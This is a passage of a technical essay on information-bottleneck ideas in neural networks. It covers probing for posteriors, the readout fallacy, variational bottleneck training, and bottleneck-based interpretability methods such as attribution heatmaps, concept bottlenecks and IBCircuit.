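Spiridonov and colleagues found a similar conflict in Gaussian models of patches from ResNet18. In two layers, the trained filters carried less mutual information than random filters, but at low noise the trained filters' input was more recoverable. The researchers therefore do not present recoverability as an estimate of mutual information. Recoverability also does not measure relevance, because the method uses no labels.

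### What a decoder could read and what the network reads

Measuring usable information instead of mutual information requires choosing which decoders to allow. A weak decoder may miss information that the network uses, but a powerful one may compute much of the answer itself. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) points out that a sufficiently flexible decoder can extract the right answer from a layer that only copies the input. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews criticism that probe results also depend on the amount of data and the training settings.

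The choice of comparison also affects the result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a study by Hewitt and colleagues of what a language model's deeper layers contain beyond the initial representation of each word. If researchers score a deeper layer and the initial representation separately, a layer that has gained information about context but lost some about the word itself may seem to have gained little. Hewitt and colleagues instead trained one decoder on the initial representation and another on both together. The second decoder's improvement over the first showed that deeper layers add more than separate scores had suggested.

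A natural choice of decoder is the architecture of the layers that follow T, as in the experiment with 562 networks. This excludes information that those layers could never use. But the decoder's weights are freshly trained, and the network's own weights may not use the information the decoder extracts. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probes in general measure whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role in the output. In the earlier example of a layer that the output bypasses, a decoder could use the layer's information about the label even though the output doesn't depend on that layer.

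For questions such as whether a simple classifier could use a frozen representation, usable information is a better measure than I(T;Y), and the choice of decoder is part of the question. It helps less with telling mechanisms apart. The two parity networks that combine different pairs of bits still get the same score. A logistic regression can use none of the information about the parity in either network's hidden layer, and a decoder network with a hidden layer can use all of it in both, so neither result shows which bits each parity network combined.

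## Can the criterion tell computing an answer from copying the input?

The bottleneck gave the two parity networks the same score because their hidden layers kept the same amount of information about the input. It can distinguish mechanisms that keep different amounts. A layer that contains only the answer to a problem and a layer that copies the whole problem are both sufficient, but only the first is minimal. In *When sufficiency is insufficient* (December 2025), Kalburge and Lengyel used this difference to test whether networks that perform well under uncertainty represent probabilities internally.

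### Decoding an answer from a copy

Their question is about posteriors, where a posterior is the probability distribution over a hidden cause given the evidence. If the cause is the target Y and the evidence is the input x, the posterior is the forecast p(y|x) from earlier sections.

Suppose two instruments measure an object's position. One reads 10, with an error variance of 1, and the other reads 14, with an error variance of 3. If the errors are Gaussian and all positions were equally likely beforehand, the posterior mean weights each reading by one over its error variance, which gives (10 + 14/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 11. The posterior variance is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

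A network that computes the posterior can pass on just 11 and 0.75, while one that copies its input passes on both readings and both variances. A flexible probe can do the arithmetic itself, so it can output the correct posterior from either network. Kalburge and Lengyel call it the *readout fallacy* to conclude from the probe's success that the network computed the posterior.

*Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) gives a biological example. The retina's response to a picture contains everything that later visual areas use to recognise the object in it. A decoder could therefore read the object's category from the retina, but it would have to do roughly the same work as those areas.

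The fallacy matters for an earlier claim by Orhan and Ma (2017) that probabilistic inference emerges naturally in ordinary networks. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, they trained small networks on nine tasks modelled on perception experiments and gave them only the correct answers as feedback, never probabilities. They based their claim on the networks' near-optimal performance.

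They checked that a hidden layer contained the uncertainty as well as the best estimate by freezing the layer and building it into a larger network with a third cue. In the example, suppose a third instrument reads 17 with a variance of 1.5. The best estimate from all three readings is 13. Calculating this from the earlier estimate of 11 also requires its variance, 0.75, which determines how much weight the 11 gets. The enlarged networks performed nearly optimally, so the frozen layers had kept most of the information about uncertainty. But as Kalburge and Lengyel point out, a layer that copied the first two cues would also pass this test.

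Abdullah X found a similar problem in small transformers (*Markovian Circuit Tracing*, 2026). The transformers predicted sequences from artificial processes with four hidden states, for which the correct beliefs about the current state can be calculated exactly. A linear probe recovered these beliefs with an R² of 0.93 when the symbols made the state easy to infer, and 0.78 when they made it hard. But it did about equally well on untrained transformers of the same design, and a probe that saw only the last four symbols matched or beat both. The beliefs were easy to decode because recent symbols contain most of the evidence, not because training had taught the network to calculate them.

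A probe can also decode a quantity from activations at a position where the network does not use it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find the digit at position D when a number N is written in base B. The textbook method divides N by B^D, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by B. Linear probes recovered the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 from the activations where D appears in the prompt, which suggests that the networks follow the textbook method.

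Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that position with what those positions would have read in a different prompt. When the prompts differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When they differed only in D, the networks gave the other prompt's answer 99.8% of the time. The output takes only D from that position, although the quotient is available there. The experiment tests only this route, so it doesn't rule out a quotient elsewhere in the network.

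Information can even reach a network's final scores without affecting its answer. In an example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score for class 0 is always 0, while the score for class 1 is −2 when the correct class is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The network always chooses class 0, so it is wrong half the time if the classes are equally common, but a probe can identify the correct class from the two scores every time.

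### A second probe for the input

Kalburge and Lengyel's remedy is to require minimality as well. They look for the representation with the lowest complexity among those that lose at most α bits of relevance:

$$\min_T\ I(X;T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;Y\,|\,T) \le \alpha$$

With α = 0, the solution is the minimal sufficient representation, which distinguishes inputs only if they lead to different posteriors. For example, let Y be a fair bit and let X be two independent noisy copies of it, each correct 90% of the time. The inputs 01 and 10 both leave Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a layer that contains only the posterior merges them. Its complexity is 1.50 bits, compared with 1.68 bits for a layer that copies the input. Both layers have a relevance of 0.74 bits, so they differ only in complexity.

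To avoid estimating mutual information, Kalburge and Lengyel use the losses of trained probes instead, which makes their test a relative of usable information. They call the result the *functional information bottleneck*. They apply it to finished networks and don't train any network to compress. It uses three probes:

- A posterior probe, with 512 hidden neurons in the simpler tasks, tries to output the correct posterior from T. The posterior is a list of probabilities for 200 to 300 small intervals, so the probe has to capture its whole shape. A low loss means that T is approximately sufficient.
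- An input probe tries to reconstruct the input from T. A high loss means that T has discarded much of the input.
- A linear posterior probe has the same aim as the larger posterior probe but no hidden layer. It tests whether the posterior is in an easily readable form.

A *strong* probabilistic representation contains the posterior and has irreversibly discarded the rest of the input. A *weak* one may also keep other information about the input, as long as a linear readout can extract the posterior and ignore everything else. A layer that holds 11 and 0.75 alongside the original readings is weak in this sense. This is how the strong test treats five possible layers, assuming ideal probes:

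| What the layer contains | Posterior readable | Input recoverable | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the input | Yes | Yes | No |
| The posterior, calculated from the input | Yes | No | Yes |
| The posterior, taken from a lookup table | Yes | No | Yes |
| The posterior and a copy of the input | Yes | Yes | No |
| The best estimate without its uncertainty | No | No | No |

### Three tasks with known posteriors

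Kalburge and Lengyel took three of Orhan and Ma's tasks, in all of which the correct posterior can be calculated.

In *cue combination*, the input is the spike counts of two groups of 50 simulated neurons. Each neuron responds most strongly to its own preferred position, and its spike count is random. Both groups respond to the same position, which the network has to estimate. Each group's average response is multiplied by a gain that changes from trial to trial, and a group that produces more spikes is a more reliable cue. To a good approximation, the posterior mean is the average of all the neurons' preferred positions, weighted by their spike counts, and the posterior variance is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes. A minimal code can therefore replace the 100 spike counts with a few numbers.

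In *coordinate transformation*, each group responds to its own position, and the network has to estimate their sum. A minimal code for a sum near 8 would not distinguish positions near 3 and 5 from positions near 2 and 6.

In *Kalman filtering*, a hidden position changes over 40 time steps, and the network receives one noisy measurement at each step. The Kalman filter, which is optimal when the noise levels are known, keeps a running estimate and its variance. Suppose it predicts a position of 2 with a variance of 1, and the next measurement is 4. The new estimate is 3 if the measurement also has a variance of 1, and 3.6 if the measurement's variance is only 0.25. After each update, the filter can discard the measurement.

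Kalburge and Lengyel used networks with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons for the first two tasks. For Kalman filtering, they used a recurrent network with 13 hidden units, whose activations feed back into the network at the next step. They trained all the networks only to reduce the squared error of the estimate.

Two other networks served as comparisons for each trained network. The copying network's hidden layer was the input itself or, in the Kalman task, the latest 13 measurements. Thirteen are enough because a measurement's weight shrinks quickly. At the highest noise level in the task, each step multiplies the weight by about 0.47, which leaves about 1/20,000 of it after 13 steps. The ideal network's hidden layer encoded only the correct posterior. The input probe's results need to be compared with those for the ideal network because even a perfect posterior reveals something about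 the input, such as roughly where the spikes occurred.

Another reference point was a forecast with the correct mean but the same width on every trial. The paper's appendix calculates this width with a formula that minimises the divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the probes' loss. If half the trials have a posterior variance of 1 and half have 4, the formula gives a variance of 1.6, but 2.5 would give the lowest loss. The reference line may therefore be slightly misplaced, but the comparison with the copying and ideal networks doesn't depend on it.

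### How much of the input the networks kept

The feedforward networks gave nearly optimal estimates in both tasks, and the posterior probe did well on their hidden layers. But the input probe reconstructed the spike counts about as well from these layers as from the copying network, so training had changed how the networks represented the input without removing much of its information.

This held whether the networks trained on all five gain levels or only on the lowest and highest. It held only partly when they trained on the two lowest gains and had to handle higher ones. Some of those networks first made the posterior easy to decode, then gradually lost information about the input, and ended up no better than the forecast with a fixed width. They compressed the input but also discarded the uncertainty, which the input probe alone would not have shown.

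A shorter conference paper, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), reports the same tests for feedforward networks with different starting weights. Small starting weights, which tend to produce more structured representations, led to some early compression in coordinate transformation, but this compression soon disappeared as the posterior became easier to decode. None of the networks showed the sequence of fitting and then compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found in theirs.

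The recurrent networks also estimated the hidden position well and discarded some of their input. Kalburge and Lengyel trained separate input probes to recover the latest measurement and those from one, two, four and seven steps earlier. Older measurements were harder to recover, but the networks kept considerably more information about them than the ideal filter did. The posterior was also harder to decode from the recurrent networks than from either comparison network. Both results got worse during training.

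Reducing the recurrent layer to five units should have made copying a poor strategy, because five measurements aren't enough to reconstruct the full posterior. The networks still didn't compress like the ideal filter, and they encoded uncertainty no better than the copying network. However, five units probably couldn't represent the posterior exactly, because it takes nine numbers to describe. The noise level is unknown and can take five values, so the posterior is a mixture of five bell curves, with five means and four independent weights. The comparison is still fair, since Kalburge and Lengyel gave the ideal code as many units as the network.

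They also reduced the hidden layer for cue combination from 200 neurons to 6. They reasoned that four numbers describe everything relevant, so a network with a minimal code should still perform well, but performance fell considerably. I think this is weaker evidence than the probe results. The network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden neurons, while the correct estimate is roughly a ratio of two totals. Six ReLU neurons can carry both totals, but no weighted sum of so few neurons approximates a ratio well. Even a network with a minimal code could therefore need many neurons to produce its answer.

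The tests for weak representations gave mixed results. In cue combination, a linear probe could read the posterior from the trained networks, but also from the copying network, because the log posterior is a linear function of the spike counts. So the weak test can't distinguish computing from copying in this task. In coordinate transformation, the trained networks' code was more linear than the copy and less linear than the ideal code, but the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks. In Kalman filtering, there was little sign of an easily readable posterior.

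### What the two papers disagree about

For the feedforward networks, Kalburge and Lengyel's measurements mostly agree with Orhan and Ma's, although Kalburge and Lengyel present their findings as contrary. In both papers, the networks estimate well and their hidden layers preserve information about uncertainty. The disagreement is mainly about whether preserved information counts as a representation of the posterior.

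Orhan and Ma partly anticipated the objection. They expected information about the posterior's shape to be decodable even if the task didn't require it, because random projections of an input also preserve much of its information. But they also showed that training does more than preserve information. When they left the hidden weights random and trained only the output, the error in cue combination was more than double the optimum. A trained hidden layer keeps about as much information as a copy would, but arranges it so that a simple weighted sum gives a good estimate.

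Orhan and Ma also described a specific code for uncertainty. In coordinate transformation, a higher gain made fewer hidden neurons respond, while the average activity stayed about the same. Sparsity therefore indicates how reliable the input is, but it could encode the gain rather than the uncertainty. Lippl and colleagues discuss this ambiguity in brains. A decoder can use neurons that respond to how dark a scene is to work out how uncertain the animal should be, even if those neurons don't represent uncertainty.

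Their solution, called source invariance, is to vary several sources of uncertainty, such as darkness and rain. A representation of uncertainty should respond in the same way to all combinations that make the observer equally uncertain. Source invariance resembles minimality but covers only the sources that the experimenters think to vary. Kalburge and Lengyel argue that a minimal code is automatically insensitive to all sources.

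### How much a pass or a failure shows

Failing the input test is more informative than passing it. A layer fails if a probe can accurately reconstruct the input from it, which shows that the layer contains that information, but it may pass just because the probe is too weak. For example, a layer that contained the posterior and a well-encrypted copy of the input would pass.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) mentions control tasks, which probing research uses to check for this kind of problem. They test whether a probe's success reflects the representation or the probe's capacity. Kalburge and Lengyel's comparison networks provide some control over capacity, because the same kinds of probe are applied to the copy, the ideal code and the trained network.

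A very strong input probe creates the opposite problem, because it may recover details that the next layer could never extract and the rest of the network therefore can't use. Kalburge and Lengyel mention this possibility and leave the effect of probe size for future work.

The results are therefore good evidence that the feedforward networks' hidden layers don't hold a minimal code for the posterior, but weaker evidence that the networks never compute the posterior. A layer can hold a calculated posterior alongside a copy of the input, and the strong test can't distinguish it from a layer that holds only the copy. This would be a serious problem when testing transformers, because each layer adds its result to a running total that also contains the original input. The total would fail the test even if a component calculated the posterior perfectly.

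Passing the test would not identify an algorithm either, just as a correct parity doesn't show which bits a network combined first. A lookup table of correct posteriors would pass. So would a network that sums the spikes from both groups before computing a posterior, or one that computes a posterior from the first group and updates it with the second.

### When a network may need its input later

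Discarding the input is sensible only if nothing else will depend on it. Suppose the first instrument turns out to have been broken after the two readings have been combined. A network that kept both readings can still use the second one, 14, but a network that kept only 11 and 0.75 can't separate the good reading from the bad one.

Kalburge and Lengyel define the weak form because they accept that permanently losing information may be a poor strategy for an agent that doesn't know its future tasks. They also require minimality only of a particular group of neurons, not of a whole brain. Lippl and colleagues go further and expect that one group of neurons could plausibly represent both uncertainty and its sources. They treat invariance as a matter of degree.

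The strong form is clearly too strict for large language models, because they may have to repeat an earlier word exactly. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six such models long strings of letters from 40 artificial processes with hidden states. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs about the current state with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Good predictions alone would not have shown this, because the model studied most closely typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

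Balcells and colleagues also altered the part of the activations that their probes had identified. The predictions stayed about as good as the unaltered model's when they inserted suitable beliefs, but became much worse when they inserted unrelated ones. This is evidence that the models use the beliefs, whether or not they have discarded the letters.

A minimality test's result depends on the target, as any bottleneck score does. In most of these processes, two different beliefs about the hidden state can imply the same probabilities for the next letter but different probabilities for later ones. A layer minimal for the next letter would merge the two beliefs, and the model would predict the later letters badly. A layer that keeps them apart has surplus information if the target is the next letter, but not if it is the whole continuation.

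### The need for a correct posterior

The posterior probe must be trained on correct posteriors, so Kalburge and Lengyel chose simple tasks. For photographs, nobody has an exact model of how causes produce images, so there is no agreed posterior to decode.

Even in a simple task, the correct posterior depends on assumptions about how the evidence arises. Lippl and colleagues point out that almost any calculation is correct Bayesian inference under some set of assumptions. For example, a driver might estimate a car's speed by averaging a typical speed, weighted by a/(1+a), and a measurement, weighted by 1/(1+a), where a is larger when visibility is worse. This could be just a rule of thumb, but it is also the exact Bayesian answer if speeds vary around the typical one with a variance of 1 and measurement errors have a variance of a.

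Kalburge and Lengyel make their question testable by fixing one set of assumptions, but their test can then miss inference from different assumptions. For example, a network that treats the two instruments as equally reliable combines 10 and 14 into an estimate of 12 with a fixed variance. If the true reliabilities change from trial to trial, no probe can recover the correct estimate of 11 from that mean and variance. The network then fails the posterior test, even though it followed the rules of probability from a false premise.

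Lippl and colleagues propose a test in which the researcher infers a subject's assumptions from one task and uses them to predict its behaviour in another, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right assumptions beforehand. Suppose the subject learns that a reward equals the square of a quantity, at a time when it knows that quantity almost exactly. Later the quantity is uncertain, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. A subject that uses the whole distribution should expect a reward of 3² + 4 = 13, while one that uses only the best estimate will expect 9.

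Lippl and colleagues restrict training on the new task to a narrow range of conditions, so the subject can't learn the right responses to the other conditions directly. In Orhan and Ma's test with a third cue, by contrast, the enlarged network could train on the new task until it had learned to use whatever the frozen layer contained.

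## What does a bottleneck explain when it is built into a method?

Most of the tests so far were of already-trained networks. Researchers also minimise the bottleneck objective directly, either to train a new network or to find which parts of an existing one matter. Amjad and Geiger showed that for a deterministic network the objective is usually either infinite or unchanged by small changes to the weights, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by adding noise to the representation and replacing each of the two scores with a bound. The four methods described later in this section adapt the same idea.

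### A noisy encoder and two bounds

The variational information bottleneck has three parts:

- A noisy encoder, p(t|x). For each coordinate of T, a network computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ from the input, and T is a random draw from that Gaussian.
- A decoder, q(y|t), which predicts the target from T.
- A fixed prior, r(t), which is the same for every input. Alemi and colleagues used a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate.

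The decoder and the prior supply the two bounds described earlier as ways to estimate the scores. H(Y) minus the decoder's average loss is a lower bound on relevance, and the average divergence of p(t|x) from the prior is an upper bound on complexity. Alemi and colleagues let β multiply complexity, so a larger β means more compression. Combining the bounds gives

$$\beta I(X;T) - I(T;Y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y|T)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,D[\,p(t|X)\,\|\,r(t)\,] - H(Y)$$

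H(Y) does not depend on the network, so training minimises the other two terms on the right: the prediction loss and the penalty for departing from the prior. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes μ and σ for an input.
2. The computer draws ε from a standard Gaussian and sets t = μ + σε. Since the randomness enters from outside, the gradient can pass through μ and σ.
3. The decoder predicts the target from t, which gives the loss.
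4. For each coordinate, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. It is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the decoder together.

On MNIST, with 256 coordinates, a logistic regression as the decoder and β = 0.001, this method misclassified 1.13% of test images. An ordinary network misclassified 1.38%, and one with dropout 1.34%. The best earlier result that Alemi and colleagues cite is 1.17%, from a method that penalises overconfident predictions. On the 10,000 test images, this method therefore made 25, 21 and 4 fewer errors than these three. Alemi and colleagues do not claim to have found the best safeguard against overfitting, but they also report better resistance to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors.

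### What made the method work

Amjad and Geiger argue that results like these come from the changes that made the objective computable, not from the bottleneck principle. All three changes make the objective depend on how T's values are arranged, which does not affect the exact scores.

The noise spreads each input over a range of values of the representation T. A decoder can separate two classes reliably only if their ranges don't overlap, so training pushes the classes apart. Drawing several values of T for the same image has much the same effect as adding training data. Alemi and colleagues attribute the resistance to adversarial examples to the noise, which makes a tiny change to an image less likely to pass through the bottleneck.

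The penalty depends on the scale of the representation. Suppose T has one coordinate, with μ = 1 for half the inputs and μ = −1 for the rest, and σ = 0.1. The two groups barely overlap, so the complexity is 1 bit, and the penalty is 3.3 bits. If the encoder multiplies both μ and σ by ten, the complexity is still 1 bit, but the penalty rises to 72 bits. The bound therefore favours compact representations over spread-out ones that carry the same information.

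The prediction loss rewards only what the decoder can read, which makes it a measure of usable information.

The MNIST results also differ from what the exact objective would give. With noiseless labels, any β between 0 and 1 should produce a representation that keeps only the label, about 3.32 bits. In the experiment, the error rate rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, and the best networks had penalties of 10 to 100 bits. The penalty is an upper bound, so these networks may have been closer to 3.32 bits, but either way the best results did not come from closely matching the theoretical optimum.

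Amjad and Geiger write in their abstract that the successes must be attributed to the changes, but in their discussion they write "at least partly". The weaker claim is easier to defend because they did not train networks that isolate the effect of each ingredient. Noise alone may not be enough, since dropout also adds noise and did slightly worse on MNIST. But if the penalty helped, it may have done so by keeping the representation compact, which would not justify the exact score. Amjad and Geiger suggest designing penalties that directly enforce the properties people want, such as tight clusters that are far apart.

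A tighter bound also leaves open what the bottleneck explains. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) takes the training loss that Alemi and colleagues minimise and subtracts either the average entropy of the decoder's predictions or H(Y), whichever is smaller. The new bound is tighter than that loss only because Alemi and colleagues dropped the constant H(Y). With the constant restored, their bound is at least as tight. In training, the new term rewards less confident predictions, much like the penalty on overconfidence that Alemi and colleagues used for comparison.

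For the methods that follow, reaching an IB optimum matters less than giving faithful explanations, meaning ones that are true of the network they describe.

### Noise inside a trained classifier

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses a bottleneck to explain single decisions of existing image classifiers without changing their weights. It produces a heatmap of how many bits each part of the image contributes to the decision.

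The method works on a middle layer whose activations still correspond to places in the image. Each activation a gets a gate λ between 0 and 1, and the next layer receives

$$T = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

where ε is Gaussian noise with the activation's usual mean and variance. An open gate passes the activation unchanged, and a closed one passes only noise. For one image, the procedure is:

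1. Start with every gate almost fully open, at 0.993.
2. Make ten copies of the image, add different noise to each, and run the rest of the network.
3. Adjust the gates to reduce the loss for the chosen class plus β times the information penalty. Do this ten times.
4. Convert the gates into bits, add up the bits at each location, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The penalty is again a divergence from a fixed Gaussian. For an activation one standard deviation from its mean, a gate of 0.5 passes 0.64 bits and a gate of 0.9 passes 3.19 bits. The total overestimates the information because the formula treats the activations as independent. Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the gates, so a new image needs no separate optimisation.

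In one photograph, the monkeys' faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none. These amounts depend on β as well as the image. A smaller β lets more bits through, while a very large β lets none through and leaves a uniform heatmap.

Schulz and colleagues compared their heatmaps with those from ten other methods on two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They used three tests:

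- They removed parts of the image in the order given by the heatmap and measured the effect on the output.
- They masked random parts and checked whether the effect matched the importance that the heatmap had given them.
- They measured how much of the heatmap fell inside a box around the object.

Schulz and colleagues' method beat all the others in five of six evaluations. But they tuned it on the first test, while the other methods used the settings their inventors recommended, so the first test favoured the new method. The third test does not measure faithfulness. If a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, as in an example Schulz and colleagues discuss, a faithful heatmap will highlight the tracks and miss the box around the locomotive.

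The method guarantees that an area with zero bits is not necessary for the prediction, though Schulz and colleagues add that the network might still use the area when there is no noise. The objective also rewards a high score for the chosen class rather than a match with the original output. After optimisation, the network usually gives that class a probability close to 1, even if the original probability was lower, because the noise has removed evidence for other classes. The heatmap therefore shows what is enough for the network to choose the class, and may leave out evidence that lowered the class's original probability.

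### A channel for each feature

An ordinary bottleneck comes after the encoder has seen the whole input. The encoder can therefore work out the answer first and then blur it, so the compressed versions say little about where the answer came from. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, instead gave every input feature Xᵢ its own noisy encoder and its own penalty. A decoder then combines the results T₁, T₂ and so on, and training minimises

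$$\beta \sum_i I(T_i;X_i) - I(T_1,\ldots,T_n;Y)$$

In practice, they use the same kinds of bounds as Alemi and colleagues. They start with a very small β and raise it gradually during a single training run. The network loses the least useful information first, which produces a series of increasingly rough approximations.

Murphy and Bassett's clearest test is a logic circuit with ten binary inputs and one binary output. As β rose, the network first discarded inputs 4 and 5. A later approximation used only inputs 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and the last used only input 3, which passes through the fewest gates to reach the output. The circuit has only 1,024 possible inputs, so they could calculate the relevance of every subset of the ten. Every subset the network had selected was the most informative of its size.

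This is strong evidence that the method found the most informative inputs, but it doesn't show how the circuit combines them. For the parity of three bits, the method would give each bit the same importance, whichever two the circuit combines first.

The method trains a new network to be explainable, so it can describe a relationship in data but not what another network does with the same data. But it gives a stronger guarantee than the heatmaps do, because the new network cannot use a feature whose channel carries zero bits.

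*Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information* (Murphy and Bassett, 2022) applied the method to ordinary tables of data. One task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 12 facts about the date, time and weather. With a total budget of about 2 bits, the network distinguished commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day. It also separated hot from cold, but didn't use the season or whether it was a working day. At 4 bits, it used whether it was a working day and separated the morning commute from the evening one. By 16 bits, it also distinguished winter from the other seasons.

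Murphy and Bassett measured how much the noisy codes of each pair of values overlap to see which values a channel separates. The network must treat two hours alike if their codes are identical, and can treat them differently if the codes don't overlap. But the codes don't show whether the network predicts more rentals for one hour than for the other. They therefore warn against over-interpreting the codes and suggest using the method alongside others that measure effects.

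The method's predictions can be accurate when it is not restricted to simple combinations of features. Its typical error on the bicycle data was 38 rentals, compared with about 100 for two models that only add up separate effects and 36 for the best unrestricted model. Across five datasets, it ranked first of six on two but fifth on the one about intensive care patients. For that dataset, the explanation describes a network that is less accurate than most of its rivals, and it may not apply to them.

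### Concepts and nothing else

A concept bottleneck model first computes one component for each of several concepts that people have chosen, such as whether an animal has wings, and then predicts a label from those components. People can read the components and change one to see how the prediction responds.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that training requires each component to reveal its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. In the worst case, a component could encode the whole input. Suppose the component for wings is 3 for a sparrow and 4 for a gull. Both values mean that wings are present, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the birds apart. Lowering the component to simulate a wingless animal then also changes the information about which bird it is.

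Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty on this surplus. If Tⱼ is the component for concept Cⱼ, the surplus is

$$I(X;T_j\,|\,C_j)$$

This is the term that separated complexity from relevance for noiseless labels, except that the concept replaces the label. The method bounds it using a second model that predicts the component from the concept alone. The penalty is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and that prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, the prediction is a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. The encoder adds noise with the same variance, so the penalty is half the squared distance between the encoder's centre and the predicted centre. If the concept is present and the encoder centres the component on 3.5, the penalty is 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits.

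This also gives a principled way to change a concept. In ordinary concept models, researchers usually set the component to the 5th or 95th percentile of its observed values. In the new model, they can use the distribution that the second model assigns to the concept. If the surplus is really zero, the change affects nothing in the component except the concept.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues checked whether the components contained information about properties of the input that are not among the concepts, including some that affected the label and some that did not. They report that ordinary concept models leaked such information even in simple settings and that the penalty largely prevented this. When the concepts don't fully determine the label, however, the penalty lowers accuracy because it removes surplus information that would improve the prediction.

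Like the distributed bottleneck, this method trains a new network to be explainable. It restricts what the components contain but does not explain how the first stage finds wings in an image.

### Circuits from learned gates

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, looked for circuits in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, without changing its weights. A common way to find a circuit is to replace one component's activations with those from an altered prompt, observe the effect on the output, and repeat this for the other components. Researchers have to design altered prompts for each task, and testing components one at a time can miss how they work together.

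Bian and colleagues instead put a gate on every attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text) and trained all the gates together. The formula for mixing activations and noise is the same as in the heatmap method, but each gate has one value for the whole task instead of one per image. The objective has two terms:

- The divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the noisy model. Since the target is the model's own output, the circuit should also reproduce its mistakes.
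- A penalty for information that passes through the gates, derived from an upper bound like the one that Alemi and colleagues used.

The heads with the most open gates form the circuit. A second version puts gates on the connections between components.

The experiments used two tasks that earlier researchers had studied. In the first, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second, it reads that a war lasted from 1741 to 17__ and should fill in the last two digits with a number above 41.

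Bian and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing the activations outside the circuit with activations from altered prompts and measuring how well the model still performed. This is a fairly independent check, because the method had not used altered prompts to find the circuit. On the names task, the method's circuits performed better than those of earlier methods when they had few heads, and somewhat worse when they had more than 90. On the years task, they performed about as well as circuits from ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, when they had more than 70 heads, but worse when they had few. Bian and colleagues suggest that this is because many endings are correct. The version of the method with gates on connections performed better than the earlier methods on both tasks.

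Some of their comparisons bear on Amjad and Geiger's argument because they changed only one part of the method at a time. Removing the information penalty made the method only slightly worse at recovering the known circuit for the names task, while removing the requirement to match the original output made it much worse. On the years task, replacing the penalty with a simpler one on the probability that each gate is open clearly lowered performance for circuits with more than 20 heads. Replacing the Gaussian noise with a different kind of gate improved performance for circuits with fewer than about 45 heads and lowered it for larger ones. The particular noise and penalty seem to matter, but these results do not show that this is because they approximate mutual information.

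### When two features carry the same information

All four methods reward leaving things out, so they have to choose when two features are interchangeable. In the earlier example, the input is two bits that are always equal, and the target is their common value. These are some ways in which the distributed bottleneck could divide its bits, with the value of its objective at β = 0.1 (lower is better):

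| What the channels pass on | Ordinary complexity | Sum over channels | Relevance | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.90 |
| The second bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.90 |
| Both bits | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.80 |
| Each bit half the time, independently | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.65 |

Ordinary complexity is the same whether a network reads one bit or both. Adding up the channels separates the two cases, and reading a single bit scores better under the objective. But the objective doesn't determine which bit is read, so the choice may depend on the starting weights. A second training run could assign all the importance to the bit that the first run ignored.

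If the copies are not quite interchangeable, which ones the network keeps can be informative. Murphy and Bassett trained a network to predict the colour at each point of the *Mona Lisa* from the point's position along six axes, any two of which are enough to locate it. As β rose, the network came to rely on two axes, because some axes describe the colours with less information than others. They conclude that redundancy is not a serious problem for the method. That is true for prediction, but anyone who saw only the final approximation could wrongly infer that the other four axes carry no information about colour.

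The same caution may apply to their study of glass. They used 100 measurements of the density of particles around each particle to predict which ones would start a sudden rearrangement. The network relied mainly on densities at distances where neighbours are rare, while earlier researchers, using a different method, had found that distances where neighbours are common were the most informative. The information in measurements at similar distances may overlap, so each method could have relied on a different part of the same information.

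With an existing network, the result also depends on how the network combines the copies. Suppose two attention heads each add 2 to the score for "Mary" relative to "John", and the model considers only these names. With both heads, it gives "Mary" a probability of 98%, with one 88%, and with neither 50%. If closing a gate simply removes the head's contribution, the divergence from the original prediction is 0.105 bits with one head and 0.870 bits with none. The best circuit then depends on the price of keeping a head:

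- Below 0.105 bits per head, it contains both heads.
- Between 0.105 and 0.765 bits, it contains one head, and either will do.
- Above 0.765 bits, it contains neither.

If the second head instead becomes active only when the first one fails, closing its gate does not hurt performance, and the method leaves it out however small the penalty on open gates. Bian and colleagues want their circuits to exclude redundant components, so this is the intended result. But their faithfulness test would not reveal the omission, since a circuit with the first head alone performs just as well. Finding the second head requires disabling the first.

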